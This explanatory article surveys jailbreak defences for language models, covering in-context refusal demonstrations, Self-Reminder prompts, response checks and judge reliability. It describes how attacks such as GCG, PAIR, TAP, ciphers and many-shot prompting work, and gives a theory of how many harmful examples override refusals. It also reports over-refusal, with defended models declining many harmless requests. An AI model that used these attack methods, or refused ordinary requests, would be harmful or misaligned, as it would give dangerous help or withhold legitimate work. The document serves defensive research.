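# Defending Aligned Language Models Against Jailbreaks with In-Context Demonstrations and Response Checks

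## Aligned models, jailbreaks and the points where a defence can act

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Companies that offer such models to the public train them further, on sample answers and on ratings of their output, until they follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful help. A model trained this way is called aligned. A jailbreak is an input designed to make an aligned model give harmful help it would normally refuse.

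Developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks better, but Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that each model needs its own training, which takes computing power, expertise and data. Two less demanding defences leave the model unchanged. In-context defence (ICD) is meant to make refusals more likely by adding demonstrations to the prompt, which are example harmful requests paired with refusals for the model to imitate. A response check covers cases where the model still fails to refuse, by testing its finished or partial output to determine whether the user may see it.

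### Refusal as a tendency

Alignment training changes how a model is likely to begin its answer to a harmful request, rather than giving it a list of forbidden topics. Tokens that open a refusal become likely, and tokens that open a helpful answer become unlikely. According to earlier work cited in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), most of this safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer, so a small shift there can change the whole answer.

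An aligned model may refuse a request on one try and comply on another, whereas a fixed rule would give the same result every time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. They drew 50 answers to each request, at a setting that makes the answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as compliant. An earlier team had drawn one answer to each and reported 31%. The two teams used different judges, and some of the requests were mild (one asked for tips on dating apps), so neither number measures danger.

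### The main kinds of jailbreak

In Xu and colleagues' notation, the attacker turns a harmful request *P* into another prompt, *T*(*P*). The attack succeeds if the model's response to *T*(*P*) provides what was requested in *P*. The response has to be judged against *P* because *T*(*P*) may look like a story or a block of code.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, catalogue 116 distinct attacks. A handful of families turn up again and again in tests of defences:

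- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a suffix, often gibberish to a human reader, whose tokens an optimiser keeps swapping. It needs access to a model's internals.
- AutoDAN breeds readable prompts by genetic search, keeping and recombining the ones that score best.
- PAIR hands the job to a second language model, which reads the target's refusals and rewrites the prompt. TAP does the same but tries several rewrites at a time and drops the weak ones.
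- Fictional framing, as in DeepInception, sets the request inside a story.
- Encoding attacks, such as CipherChat, put the request into a cipher or another unusual notation.
- Multi-turn escalation, as in Crescendo, begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over a conversation.
- A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples in which harmful requests get answers. It is ICD's own method turned round.

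Success varies so much from one attack to the next that an average can mislead. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports a test of 30 attacks on ten models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest mean attack success rate, at 9.13%. Half the attacks never worked on it, but one, Mousetrap, worked 82% of the time.

### The path of one request

Suppose an operator forbids its model to help with forgery, and a user types, "Explain how to forge a library card." This mild example stands in for requests too harmful to print. In a deployed system, the request passes through these stages.

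1. The operator's software assembles the text that the model will read. First comes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. If the operator uses ICD, the demonstrations go in here, ahead of the user's request. One might be a request for help with a fake bus pass, followed by a refusal.
2. The user's text joins the end. A prompt check, if the operator has one, tests the request before the model answers and can turn it away at once.
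3. The model generates its answer token by token. The demonstrations have their effect at this point, by changing the odds of the first few tokens.
4. A response check reads the answer, either when it is complete or while the model is still writing. The model that wrote the answer can do this itself (a self-check), or the operator can use a guard model, a separate model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or harmful.
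5. The software releases the answer to the user, or sends a standard refusal in its place.

If the user wraps the request to forge a library card in a spy story, a prompt check may detect only a story, and the demonstrations may be too unlike the prompt to help. The main advantage of checking late is that, if the model complies, its response has to contain the forging instructions in some form, so a response check can examine them. The drawback, as Mia and colleagues note, is that a check on the final answer cannot undo earlier actions, and a model with access to tools may already have sent an email or saved a file.

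Production systems often combine several of these devices, usually because one detector may catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the gain depends on how much the detectors differ in the inputs they fail on.

### Attack success and over-refusal

Two rates describe how a defence performs. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end with harmful help reaching the user. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks.

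Say a tester makes 50 attempts at the library-card request and others like it. The model refuses 32 times and complies 18 times, and a response check stops 11 of the 18. Seven harmful answers reach the tester, so the attack success rate is 7/50, or 14%. Without the check it would have been 18/50, or 36%. The tester then sends 250 harmless requests, such as "Explain how to renew a library card." The model refuses 15 of these and the check blocks another 10, so the over-refusal rate is 25/250, or 10%.

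Neither the attack success rate nor the refusal rate on harmless requests is very informative on its own. In tests by Mia and colleagues, a prompt check called Prompt Guard reduced attack success to zero, but with this check in place the system also refused all 250 harmless requests.

Most of the requests in such tests come from a few public collections. AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions published with GCG in 2023. HarmBench, from early 2024, sorts its harmful requests by type and comes with a classifier for scoring responses. XSTest has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, and researchers use the harmless ones to measure over-refusal.

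One trap lies in the word "attempt". Many researchers count a request as broken if any of several tries succeeds, and then the number of tries matters enormously. If a single try works with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries works with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that comes to 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The new attack had 392 sampled responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one.

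### Who decides what counts as harmful

The judge is the person or program that decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. The simplest judge is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success for the attacker. It can err in both directions, because a response may be useless to the attacker without containing a refusal phrase, or may include one and then help anyway. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks and found that roughly a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational wording before supplying the requested content.

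Better judges read the whole response. Some are classifiers trained for the job, such as guard models, and others are general language models instructed to grade responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared one trained classifier and three small general models on the same 596 HarmBench responses, each already labelled by three people. In the table below, precision is the share of responses the judge labelled harmful that the human majority also labelled harmful. Recall is the share of responses the human majority labelled harmful that the judge also labelled harmful. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures, which imply that people found 270 of the 596 responses harmful.

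| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So the same outputs can score anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Gao's general models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, which probably explains some of the harm they missed. But large models disagree too. Franco had five leading models from five companies judge the same 6,840 attempts, all of which an earlier scorer had flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of them as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash classified only 20.0% that way. Franco counted a jailbreak only when four of the five models agreed. Under that rule, Claude Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three Anthropic models in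 the study, but counting any attempt with at least one vote made Claude Opus 4.8 the weakest.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 and above as harmful. Four trained judges did only slightly better than chance. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the guard model Llama Guard gave a success rate within about 8 percentage points of the human one. The samples probably explain much of the difference. Schwinn's team asked people to label only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, which leaves out all the easy refusals. Their result therefore describes hard cases, but those cases may well determine the outcome of a close comparison between two defences.

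Even a judge with the same overall accuracy everywhere can distort such a comparison. If α is the true attack success rate, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses it flags and FPR the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail exactly half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its mistakes fall differently. This matters for ICD in particular. Demonstrations change how a model words its answers, and a change of wording may alter the judge's mistakes as well as the harm.

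### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

A last source of disagreement is how much the attacker knows. A fixed attack replays prompts prepared earlier, without regard to the defence. In a transferred attack, the attacker optimises prompts against one model and sends them to another. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised with the defence in place.

The name of an attack does not show which of these a test used. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on a defence of that name, uses both versions of PAIR. Its main comparisons use prompts prepared in advance, while a separate test ran PAIR live, so that each rewrite responded to what the defended system had just done.

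The success rates of transferred attacks are hard to interpret, whether high or low. Xu and colleagues built prompts on four models and tested them on three others. The best attack succeeded 43% of the time on the new models, and CipherChat succeeded less than 4% of the time. PAIR's prompts succeeded more often on the new models than on the original ones, with an average ratio of 1.34, perhaps because the original models were harder to break.

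Testing current models with fixed attacks badly understates the risk. Franco sent Claude Opus 4.8 nearly 47,000 prompts in ready-made disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates, and 80 of them (0.17%) worked. TAP, which rewrites its prompts in response to the model's answers, succeeded on 667 of 7,826 requests (8.5%). Against Claude Fable 5, the success rates were 0.04% for the fixed prompts and 5.0% for TAP.

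The same gap appears when the target is a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of them originally published with near-zero attack success rates. They chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and got success rates above 90% against most of them. They also object to the common practice of testing a defence with an off-the-shelf algorithm such as GCG, which optimises the attack but is not adapted to the defence. They deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, so their figures show what a determined attacker can achieve, and an ordinary user with a copied prompt will succeed far less often.

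## Adding examples of refusal to the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains three film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabeled fourth, the model will usually supply the missing label. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt.

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to refusal and called it in-context defence. The examples do not have to match the topic of the user's request, because they are meant to make the model more cautious in general.

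### The algorithm

ICD has three steps, and the operator needs to carry out the first two only once.

1. Collect *k* harmful requests, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. A public list such as AdvBench will do.
2. Send each request to an aligned model as it stands, with no jailbreak around it, and record the refusal. This gives *y*₁ to *y*ₖ.
3. Whenever a user sends a request *x*, give the model the prompt *P* = [*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*] and return its answer.

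If *f* is the undefended model, the defended one is *g*(*x*) = *f*([*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*]). The pairs appear as earlier exchanges in the same conversation, so an operator can use ICD on a closed model without access to its parameters or even its system prompt.

For the operator who forbids help with forgery, a prompt with two examples might look like this.

| Part of *P* | Text | Where it comes from |
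|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | "Help me make a fake bus pass." | The operator's list of harmful requests |
| *y*₁ | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Forging a travel pass is fraud and could get you into serious trouble." | A refusal recorded in step 2 |
| *x*₂ | "Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work." | The operator's list |
| *y*₂ | "I can't write a false medical note. If you're unwell, a doctor can give you a real one." | A refusal recorded in step 2 |
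| *x* | "Explain how to forge a library card." | The user |

The same two pairs of requests and refusals come before every user request, including "Explain how to renew a library card." The prompt has no example of a request that should be answered, so to answer this one properly, the model has to recognize that the refusals concern forgery.

### Self-Reminder, a written instruction

An operator could also simply tell the model to act responsibly. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) wraps each user request in two instructions. The one before the request begins, "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!", and the one after it repeats the point.

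Xie and colleagues tested this Self-Reminder on 580 prompts, made by combining 58 jailbreaks from a public website with ten harmful instructions. Each jailbreak had worked more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT. The reminder cut the attack success rate from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), from 20% to 5% on GPT-4, and from 14% to 5% on Llama-2. On Vicuna, a model built on Meta's Llama with little emphasis on safety, the rate fell only from 87% to 70%. They think this is because a reminder can only bring out values that training has already put there.

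Using only the wrapper's opening instruction or only its closing one gave weaker protection, and the closing one alone did worst. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 study the reminder's failures and rewrite it, for up to ten rounds, and the result did better than their handwritten version. Two attacks that they designed against the reminder had little success, but they wrote these prompts by hand and did not use an optimiser.

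### The original trial of ICD

Wei and colleagues compared ICD with Self-Reminder and with no defence on GPT-4 and on versions of Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen with about 7 billion parameters each. The test requests and the harmful requests in the demonstrations both came from AdvBench, so they were more alike than an operator could count on in practice. The researchers picked the demonstration requests at random and paired them with refusals written by Vicuna. They averaged results over three repetitions. They judged responses using both a list of refusal phrases and the HarmBench classifier, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed.

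The first tests used GCG suffixes transferred from other models, and PAIR. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | ICD, 1 example | ICD, 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | Vicuna | 60% | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| | Llama-2 | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| | Qwen | 35% | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| | GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 59% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
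| | Llama-2 | 26% | 25% | 16% | 2% |
| | Qwen | 43% | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| | GPT-4 | 20% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

On Vicuna, two examples stopped nearly all transferred GCG attacks, but PAIR still succeeded on almost half the requests. One likely reason is that a GCG suffix depends on the exact text around it, while PAIR writes ordinary sentences that keep their meaning when the context changes. This can't fully explain the gap, because the same two examples cut PAIR's success rate to 2% on Llama-2 and GPT-4. Vicuna's limited safety training probably matters too, as it did for Self-Reminder.

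The comparison may be a little unfair to Self-Reminder because Wei and colleagues seem to have put the reminder only in the system prompt and left out its closing half, which Xie and colleagues had found useful.

### Transferred and adaptive results

Wei and colleagues then ran GCG and AutoDAN as adaptive attacks on the three open models, this time with the demonstrations in the prompt while the optimiser searched. The averages here are calculated from their figures.

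| Attack | Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | ICD, 1 example | ICD, 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive GCG | Vicuna | 95% | 85% | 81% | 75% |
| | Llama-2 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 20% |
| | Qwen | 63% | 44% | 38% | 24% |
| | *Average* | 65% | 55% | 48% | 40% |
| Adaptive AutoDAN | Vicuna | 91% | 88% | 86% | 81% |
| | Llama-2 | 54% | 51% | 36% | 27% |
| | Qwen | 55% | 53% | 47% | 23% |
| | *Average* | 67% | 64% | 56% | 44% |

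ICD still helped on every model, and more than Self-Reminder did, but it helped less against adaptive GCG than against transferred GCG. Two examples removed 78% of the successful transferred attacks on these three models, compared with 39% of the successful adaptive attacks. On Vicuna, they removed only 21% of the successful adaptive attacks.

A good part of the drop from 60% to 4% probably reflects a mismatch between the transferred suffix and the new prompt, which an attacker can repair. The suffix was optimised without the demonstrations, so almost any change to the prompt might spoil it, whether or not the model has become more inclined to refuse. In the adaptive test, the optimiser could search for a suffix that worked despite the demonstrations, and on Vicuna it found one for three in four requests.

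The relevant figure depends on the attacker. The transferred result roughly applies to someone who pastes in a suffix from the internet. Someone running an open model on their own machine can leave out the demonstrations, so ICD offers no protection. The adaptive figures are most useful when the operator controls the prompt but the attacker can prepare against it. ICD is vulnerable to such preparation because its examples normally stay the same from one user to the next.

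Even the 40% figure may make the defence look stronger than it is. Wei and colleagues ran standard algorithms for 100 steps, the kind of off-the-shelf test that Nasr and colleagues objected to.

### Ordinary tasks and harmless requests

Wei and colleagues ran two standard tests, GLUE and MT-Bench, to see whether ICD damages normal use. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. MT-Bench scores answers to open-ended instructions out of 10.

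| Defence | GLUE, Vicuna | GLUE, GPT-4 | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 88.1 | 6.68 | 8.89 |
| ICD, 1 example | 68.4 | 88.7 | 6.78 | 9.17 |
| ICD, 2 examples | 69.8 | 89.4 | 6.59 | 9.24 |

The scores barely changed, and GPT-4's rose slightly. Generation took about 2% longer on Vicuna with two examples and less than 1% longer on GPT-4. Based on these results, Wei and colleagues called the method harmless and wrote that it avoids the false alarms of filters.

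Neither test can support the second claim. A model that refuses too readily will still label sentences correctly, because nothing in GLUE looks like a harmful request. XSTest includes harmless prompts that look harmful, and *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han et al., 2024) tested ICD on 200 of them. The over-refusal rate did not change on Mistral 7B and rose by only 1.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5, but it rose from 37% to 44% on Vicuna and from 30.5% to 48% on Llama-3 8B.

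### Improving the prompt through repeated attack and defence

Wei and colleagues chose their demonstrations at random and kept them fixed. Zhou and colleagues wanted a defence that improves as attacks improve, so they set up what they call an in-context adversarial game. It starts from 80 jailbreak prompts written by people, and each round runs as follows.

1. The defended model answers all the current jailbreak prompts, and a second model sorts them into successes and failures.
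2. An attack agent, which is a language model with instructions to find jailbreaks, rewrites the failures using the successes as a guide. AutoDAN contributes some further prompts.
3. A defence agent takes each successful jailbreak and writes a similar, milder prompt that the defended model refuses. It compares the two, proposes a strategy that might have stopped the jailbreak, and tries it out, up to three times.
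4. The defence agent turns the strategies that worked into general rules by adding to, editing or pruning the existing list. The list becomes the model's system prompt for the next round.

The defence agent also looks at harmless XSTest prompts that the model wrongly refused, so the rules do not become too strict. After ten rounds, the game stops and the operator keeps the final list.

The method produces a set of written rules with no demonstrations, so despite its name it is closer to Self-Reminder than to ICD. The published samples vary a lot, with two rules for Llama-3 and 22 for Vicuna. The Mistral list calls for multi-factor authentication, which a system prompt cannot enable a model to carry out. Rules like that can presumably only work by making the model warier.

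Zhou and colleagues tested the result with ten attacks they had not used for training in the game. Each cell below shows the average attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate on XSTest, both in percent. "Round 0" means rules written from the original 80 prompts before the attack agent had acted.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | ICD | Game, round 0 | Game, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
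| GPT-3.5 | 40.7 / 32.5 | 23.1 / 37.0 | 20.7 / 34.0 | 0.9 / 65.5 | 0.5 / 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.6 / 36.5 | 64.5 / 41.0 | 71.3 / 36.5 | 57.3 / 55.5 | 58.5 / 51.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.5 / 37.0 | 55.2 / 54.5 | 59.3 / 44.0 | 55.7 / 59.5 | 50.6 / 53.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.5 / 30.5 | 0.1 / 58.0 | 0.0 / 48.0 | 0.0 / 51.0 | 0.1 / 50.0 |

The rules worked extremely well on GPT-3.5 but only moderately well on Mistral and Vicuna. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker models' difficulty following long lists of rules. However, every defended model refused at least half of the harmless prompts.

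The table also casts some doubt on the value of the game itself, since nearly all of the protection was there at round 0. Ten rounds of attack and defence lowered Vicuna's figure by another 5 points, but Mistral ended slightly worse than it began. On GPT-3.5, the clearest gain from the further rounds was a drop in over-refusal from 65.5% to 55%.

ICD did much worse in Zhou and colleagues' trial than in its original one. GCG succeeded on the same version of Vicuna 70% of the time with ICD and 62% without it. On GPT-3.5, ICD cut GCG's success rate from 74% to 1%, but the success rate of an attack that combines several known tricks went from 90% to 93%. The two trials are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues used their own attack prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. Still, ICD is hard to rely on if its effect on the same attack and model can change from a large benefit to a slight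 harm.

Each round took one to two hours on a single graphics card. An operator may not have to repeat the work for every model, because moving a rule list to a different model raised the average attack success rate by only 2.9 points. Some increases were larger. GPT-3.5's rate, for example, rose from 0.7% with the rules developed for it to 12.1% with Vicuna's. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, changed by less than a point on all four models, even though the same models refused half of the XSTest prompts. Zhou and colleagues list their assumption of a fairly static attacker as a limitation.

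### Searching for the best single example

A more direct way to improve ICD is to try many demonstrations and keep the best. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, built a pool of 220 candidate demonstrations, 20 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They took the refusals from models that rarely comply, but excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never complied, because most of its refusals were blocks with no explanation. Almost half the pool came from Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that tends to explain why it declines, a style they consider better for other models to imitate.

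For each of 23 models, they placed each candidate example before 99 attack prompts and kept the example with the lowest attack success rate. This took about half a million model calls. To avoid repeating the search for a new model, they compared its responses to a common set of prompts with those of the 23 models, and gave it the example chosen for the model with the most similar responses.

On 30 new models, this lowered attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for an example chosen on another model from the same company. Those figures come from a judge that detects refusal phrases; with a language model as judge, the advantage shrank to about one point (22.1 compared with 21.2). The models did not need much individual treatment, since a single candidate example was the best choice for roughly 40% of them.

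More importantly, the models answered fewer harmless requests when the prompt included the best example. Of 100 such requests, the share they answered fell from 73% to 41% according to the phrase-matching judge, and from 68% to 47% according to the language-model judge. Helm and colleagues found that this loss was almost equal to the drop in successful attacks on fresh prompts, so the best examples had made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

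Two features of the study may exaggerate the problem. The harmless requests came from a collection of jailbreak conversations, so they may look more suspicious than everyday questions. The search also selected examples only for low attack success, which favours whichever example makes a model refuse most. An operator could also score the candidates on harmless requests. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that ICD is harmless.

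### Showing harmless requests being answered

If a prompt full of refusals makes a model refuse too much, the obvious remedy is to add examples of requests that get an answer. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, tried this on models that take a medical image and a written question. Over-refusal is an especially serious problem there because a clinician who asks about a scan needs a reply. Good examples are also hard to produce, since writing them normally takes medical expertise.

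They therefore had language models write the examples. GPT-4o produced harmless clinical questions with helpful answers. It would not write harmful ones, such as how to exaggerate an injury for money, so those came from WizardLM-13B, a model without safety training. Xue and colleagues paired the harmful questions with refusals from aligned models or from templates.

The test set, O2M, has 660 images from scans, X-rays and other sources, with harmful and harmless questions for each. The two models were versions 1 and 1.5 of Llava-Med, which rest on different language models (Llama-2 and Mistral). With refusals as the only examples, and no jailbreak applied, the results in percent were:

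| Refusal examples | Harmful answered, v1 | Harmless refused, v1 | Harmful answered, v1.5 | Harmless refused, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6 | 2.1 | 61.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 30.6 | 44.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 42.6 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 32.6 | 6.3 | 47.3 | 4.7 |

Adding two refusals to the prompt made version 1 refuse far more harmful questions, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. Both effects were much smaller on version 1.5. Xue and colleagues point out that version 1 refuses fewer harmless questions as more examples are added. However, it also answers more harmful ones, and the share it answers more than doubles between 4 and 16 examples. This is odd, because one would expect more refusals in the prompt to produce more refusing, and the theorem that Wei and colleagues offer for ICD implies the same. All these figures depend on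 a judge that searches for words such as "sorry" and "illegal", so some of the pattern could come from changes in how the model words its answers.

The remedy is to mix the two kinds of example. If *n*ₕ is the number of refusals and *n*ᵦ the number of harmless questions with answers, the mixing ratio is

α = *n*ₕ / (*n*ₕ + *n*ᵦ).

With four examples, α = 0.5 means two of each. Xue and colleagues tried ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They compared the results with a filter that refuses questions at random, a sensible baseline because it shows what indiscriminate refusal would achieve. Mixing the examples reduced harmful answers while limiting refusals of harmless questions, and changing the ratio let them adjust the balance between the two. Mixing also reduced the success of jailbreaks, including GCG and an attack that makes tiny changes to the image. Those two attacks were fairly weak,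 though, because they ran for at most 20 steps, a fifth of what Wei and colleagues allowed.

The order of the examples made a large difference. When the refusals came first and the helpful answers last, the models refused few harmless questions but were hardly better protected than with no examples. Putting the refusals last gave the strongest defence but also the most over-refusal. Xue and colleagues settled on a random order, which fell between the two. Recency seems to matter for a single example too, since *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a refusal works best right before the model's answer.

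## Why a few examples can change whether a model refuses

One or two examples of refusing to help with something like a fake bus pass can change how a language model answers a request about library cards, even though the examples contain no information about library cards. Wei and colleagues explain this with probability theory. They treat an aligned model as a blend of harmful and safe behaviour, and each example in the prompt changes the odds between the two.

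### A mixture of two behaviours

Let *P* be the probability distribution over everything the language model might write. Wei and colleagues split it into two parts:

*P* = λ*P*ₕ + (1 − λ)*P*ₛ

Harmful requests tend to get harmful help under *P*ₕ and refusals under *P*ₛ. The weight on *P*ₕ is λ, a number between 0 and 1. Safety training makes λ small, but Wei and colleagues assume it never reaches zero, because models learn from text that contains harmful material.

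The idea of a mixture comes from earlier theory. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) described a language model as a sum of well-behaved and ill-behaved components, which might come from different sources in its training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a more loosely related idea, that models first learn to simulate many characters and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

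The split doesn't require two separate programs inside the network. As Wolf and colleagues point out, any distribution can be divided into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved part. The real content of the theory lies in three assumptions about how the parts behave:

1. Both components give the same probability to whatever the user writes, so only the answers are evidence about which component is at work.
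2. Each component answers a request in the same way whatever came before it. Earlier conversation can matter only by moving weight from one component to the other.
3. The components give clearly different answers to harmful requests. The safe component's most likely answer is more than e^Δ times as probable under *P*ₛ as under *P*ₕ, and the reverse holds for the harmful component's most likely answer. The number Δ is positive and applies to every harmful request.

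### How each example changes the odds

Suppose the prompt contains *k* refusals, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, given in answer to the harmful requests *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. The user's request comes last. Before the model reads any of this, the odds of harmful to safe behaviour are λ/(1 − λ). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

new odds = λ/(1 − λ) × *P*ₕ(prompt)/*P*ₛ(prompt)

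Each component's probability for the whole prompt is a product with one factor for each request and one for each answer. Both components give the requests the same probability, so those factors cancel when we divide one product by the other. The factor for each answer depends only on the request just before it, because the components ignore earlier conversation. That leaves a product of *k* ratios, one per example, each of the form *P*ₕ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)/*P*ₛ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ). Since the answers are refusals, every ratio is below e^(−Δ).

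Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(new odds) < ln(λ/(1 − λ)) − *k*Δ

So each refusal lowers the log-odds of harmful behaviour by at least Δ and, by the same reasoning, each example that answers a harmful request raises them by at least Δ. The result doesn't depend on the example's topic, so a refusal about bus passes can affect an answer about library cards.

### How many examples are enough

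To turn this into a number of examples, Wei and colleagues score the harmfulness of every possible answer from 0 to 1 and take the average over the answers the model might give. They then ask how many refusals will bring that average within a small distance ε of what the safe component would produce alone. Their proof shows that the remaining gap is at most 2e^(−*k*Δ)/(1 − λ). Requiring this to be no larger than ε and solving for *k* gives the bound for refusals:

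*k* ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/(1 − λ) + ln 1/ε)

For an attacker who wants to bring the model within ε of the harmful component, the bound is the same except that λ replaces 1 − λ:

*k* ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

If λ = 0.05, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the harmful component starts with 5% of the weight, and each example's answer is at least e², or about 7.4, times as probable under one component as under the other. For refusals, the bound is ½(0.69 + 0.05 + 3.00) = 1.87, so two examples suffice. For harmful examples, it is ½(0.69 + 3.00 + 3.00) = 3.34, so the attacker needs four.

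The next table follows the weight on the harmful component in this case, supposing that each example moves the log-odds by exactly 2.

| Examples in the prompt | All refusals | All harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 99% |

Every harmful example adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the second raises the weight by 46 percentage points and the fourth by only about 4. A few examples can therefore have a large effect when the weight is near the middle of its range, and almost none when it is already near one end.

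The table also shows that the bounds overestimate how many examples are needed. Three harmful examples are enough to pass 95%. On the defender's side, the harmful component can add at most 5% to the average harm even with no examples, so the target of ε = 0.05 is already met. The formula still gives two because the proof drops a factor of λ. The theorem guarantees that a few refusals will be enough, but it doesn't show that an aligned model needs any when a harmful request is plainly worded.

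Wei and colleagues point out that ln 1/(1 − λ) is much smaller than ln 1/λ when λ is small, and that this matches their experiments, in which one or two example refusals had an effect while attacks took more examples. Fewer refusals are needed because they reinforce an aligned model's existing tendency to refuse.

In the attacker's formula, the number of harmful examples needed depends on the logarithm of λ. If better training cuts λ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, that number rises only from four to six. As long as λ is above zero and Δ stays the same, some number of examples will always be enough.

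### Refusals against harmful examples on Vicuna

Wei and colleagues also tested both kinds of example in the same prompt on Vicuna, the weakest of their models. The prompt began with the operator's refusals, followed by the attacker's harmful examples and then the harmful request. This is a fair test of the theory because the attack consists only of examples. The table gives the attack success rates, and the last row, calculated from them, shows how far the two refusals moved the log-odds of success.

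| | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 refusal | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 refusals | 1% | 36% | 56% |
| *Change in log-odds from 2 refusals* | −2.2 | −0.4 | −1.7 |

Broadly as predicted, harmful examples raise the attack success rate, examples of refusals lower it, and enough harmful examples outweigh a fixed number of refusals. Attacks with ten harmful examples and two refusals succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 45% for attacks with five harmful examples and no refusals.

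The sizes don't fit nearly so well. In the mixture, two refusals should lower the log-odds by the same amount however many harmful examples follow them, but the measured change ranges from 0.4 to 2.2. Interpolating between the undefended rates shows the same problem, since the two refusals cancelled the effect of less than one harmful example when there were five and about four when there were ten.

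Some of this may be an artefact, because the rates are averages over requests that differ in how easily Vicuna answers them, and averaging distorts log-odds. Small differences also matter more at low rates, where going from 1% to 2% adds 0.7 to the log-odds. Still, a theory in which every example counts equally also has difficulty explaining why the first refusal had a larger effect than the second in all three columns of the table.

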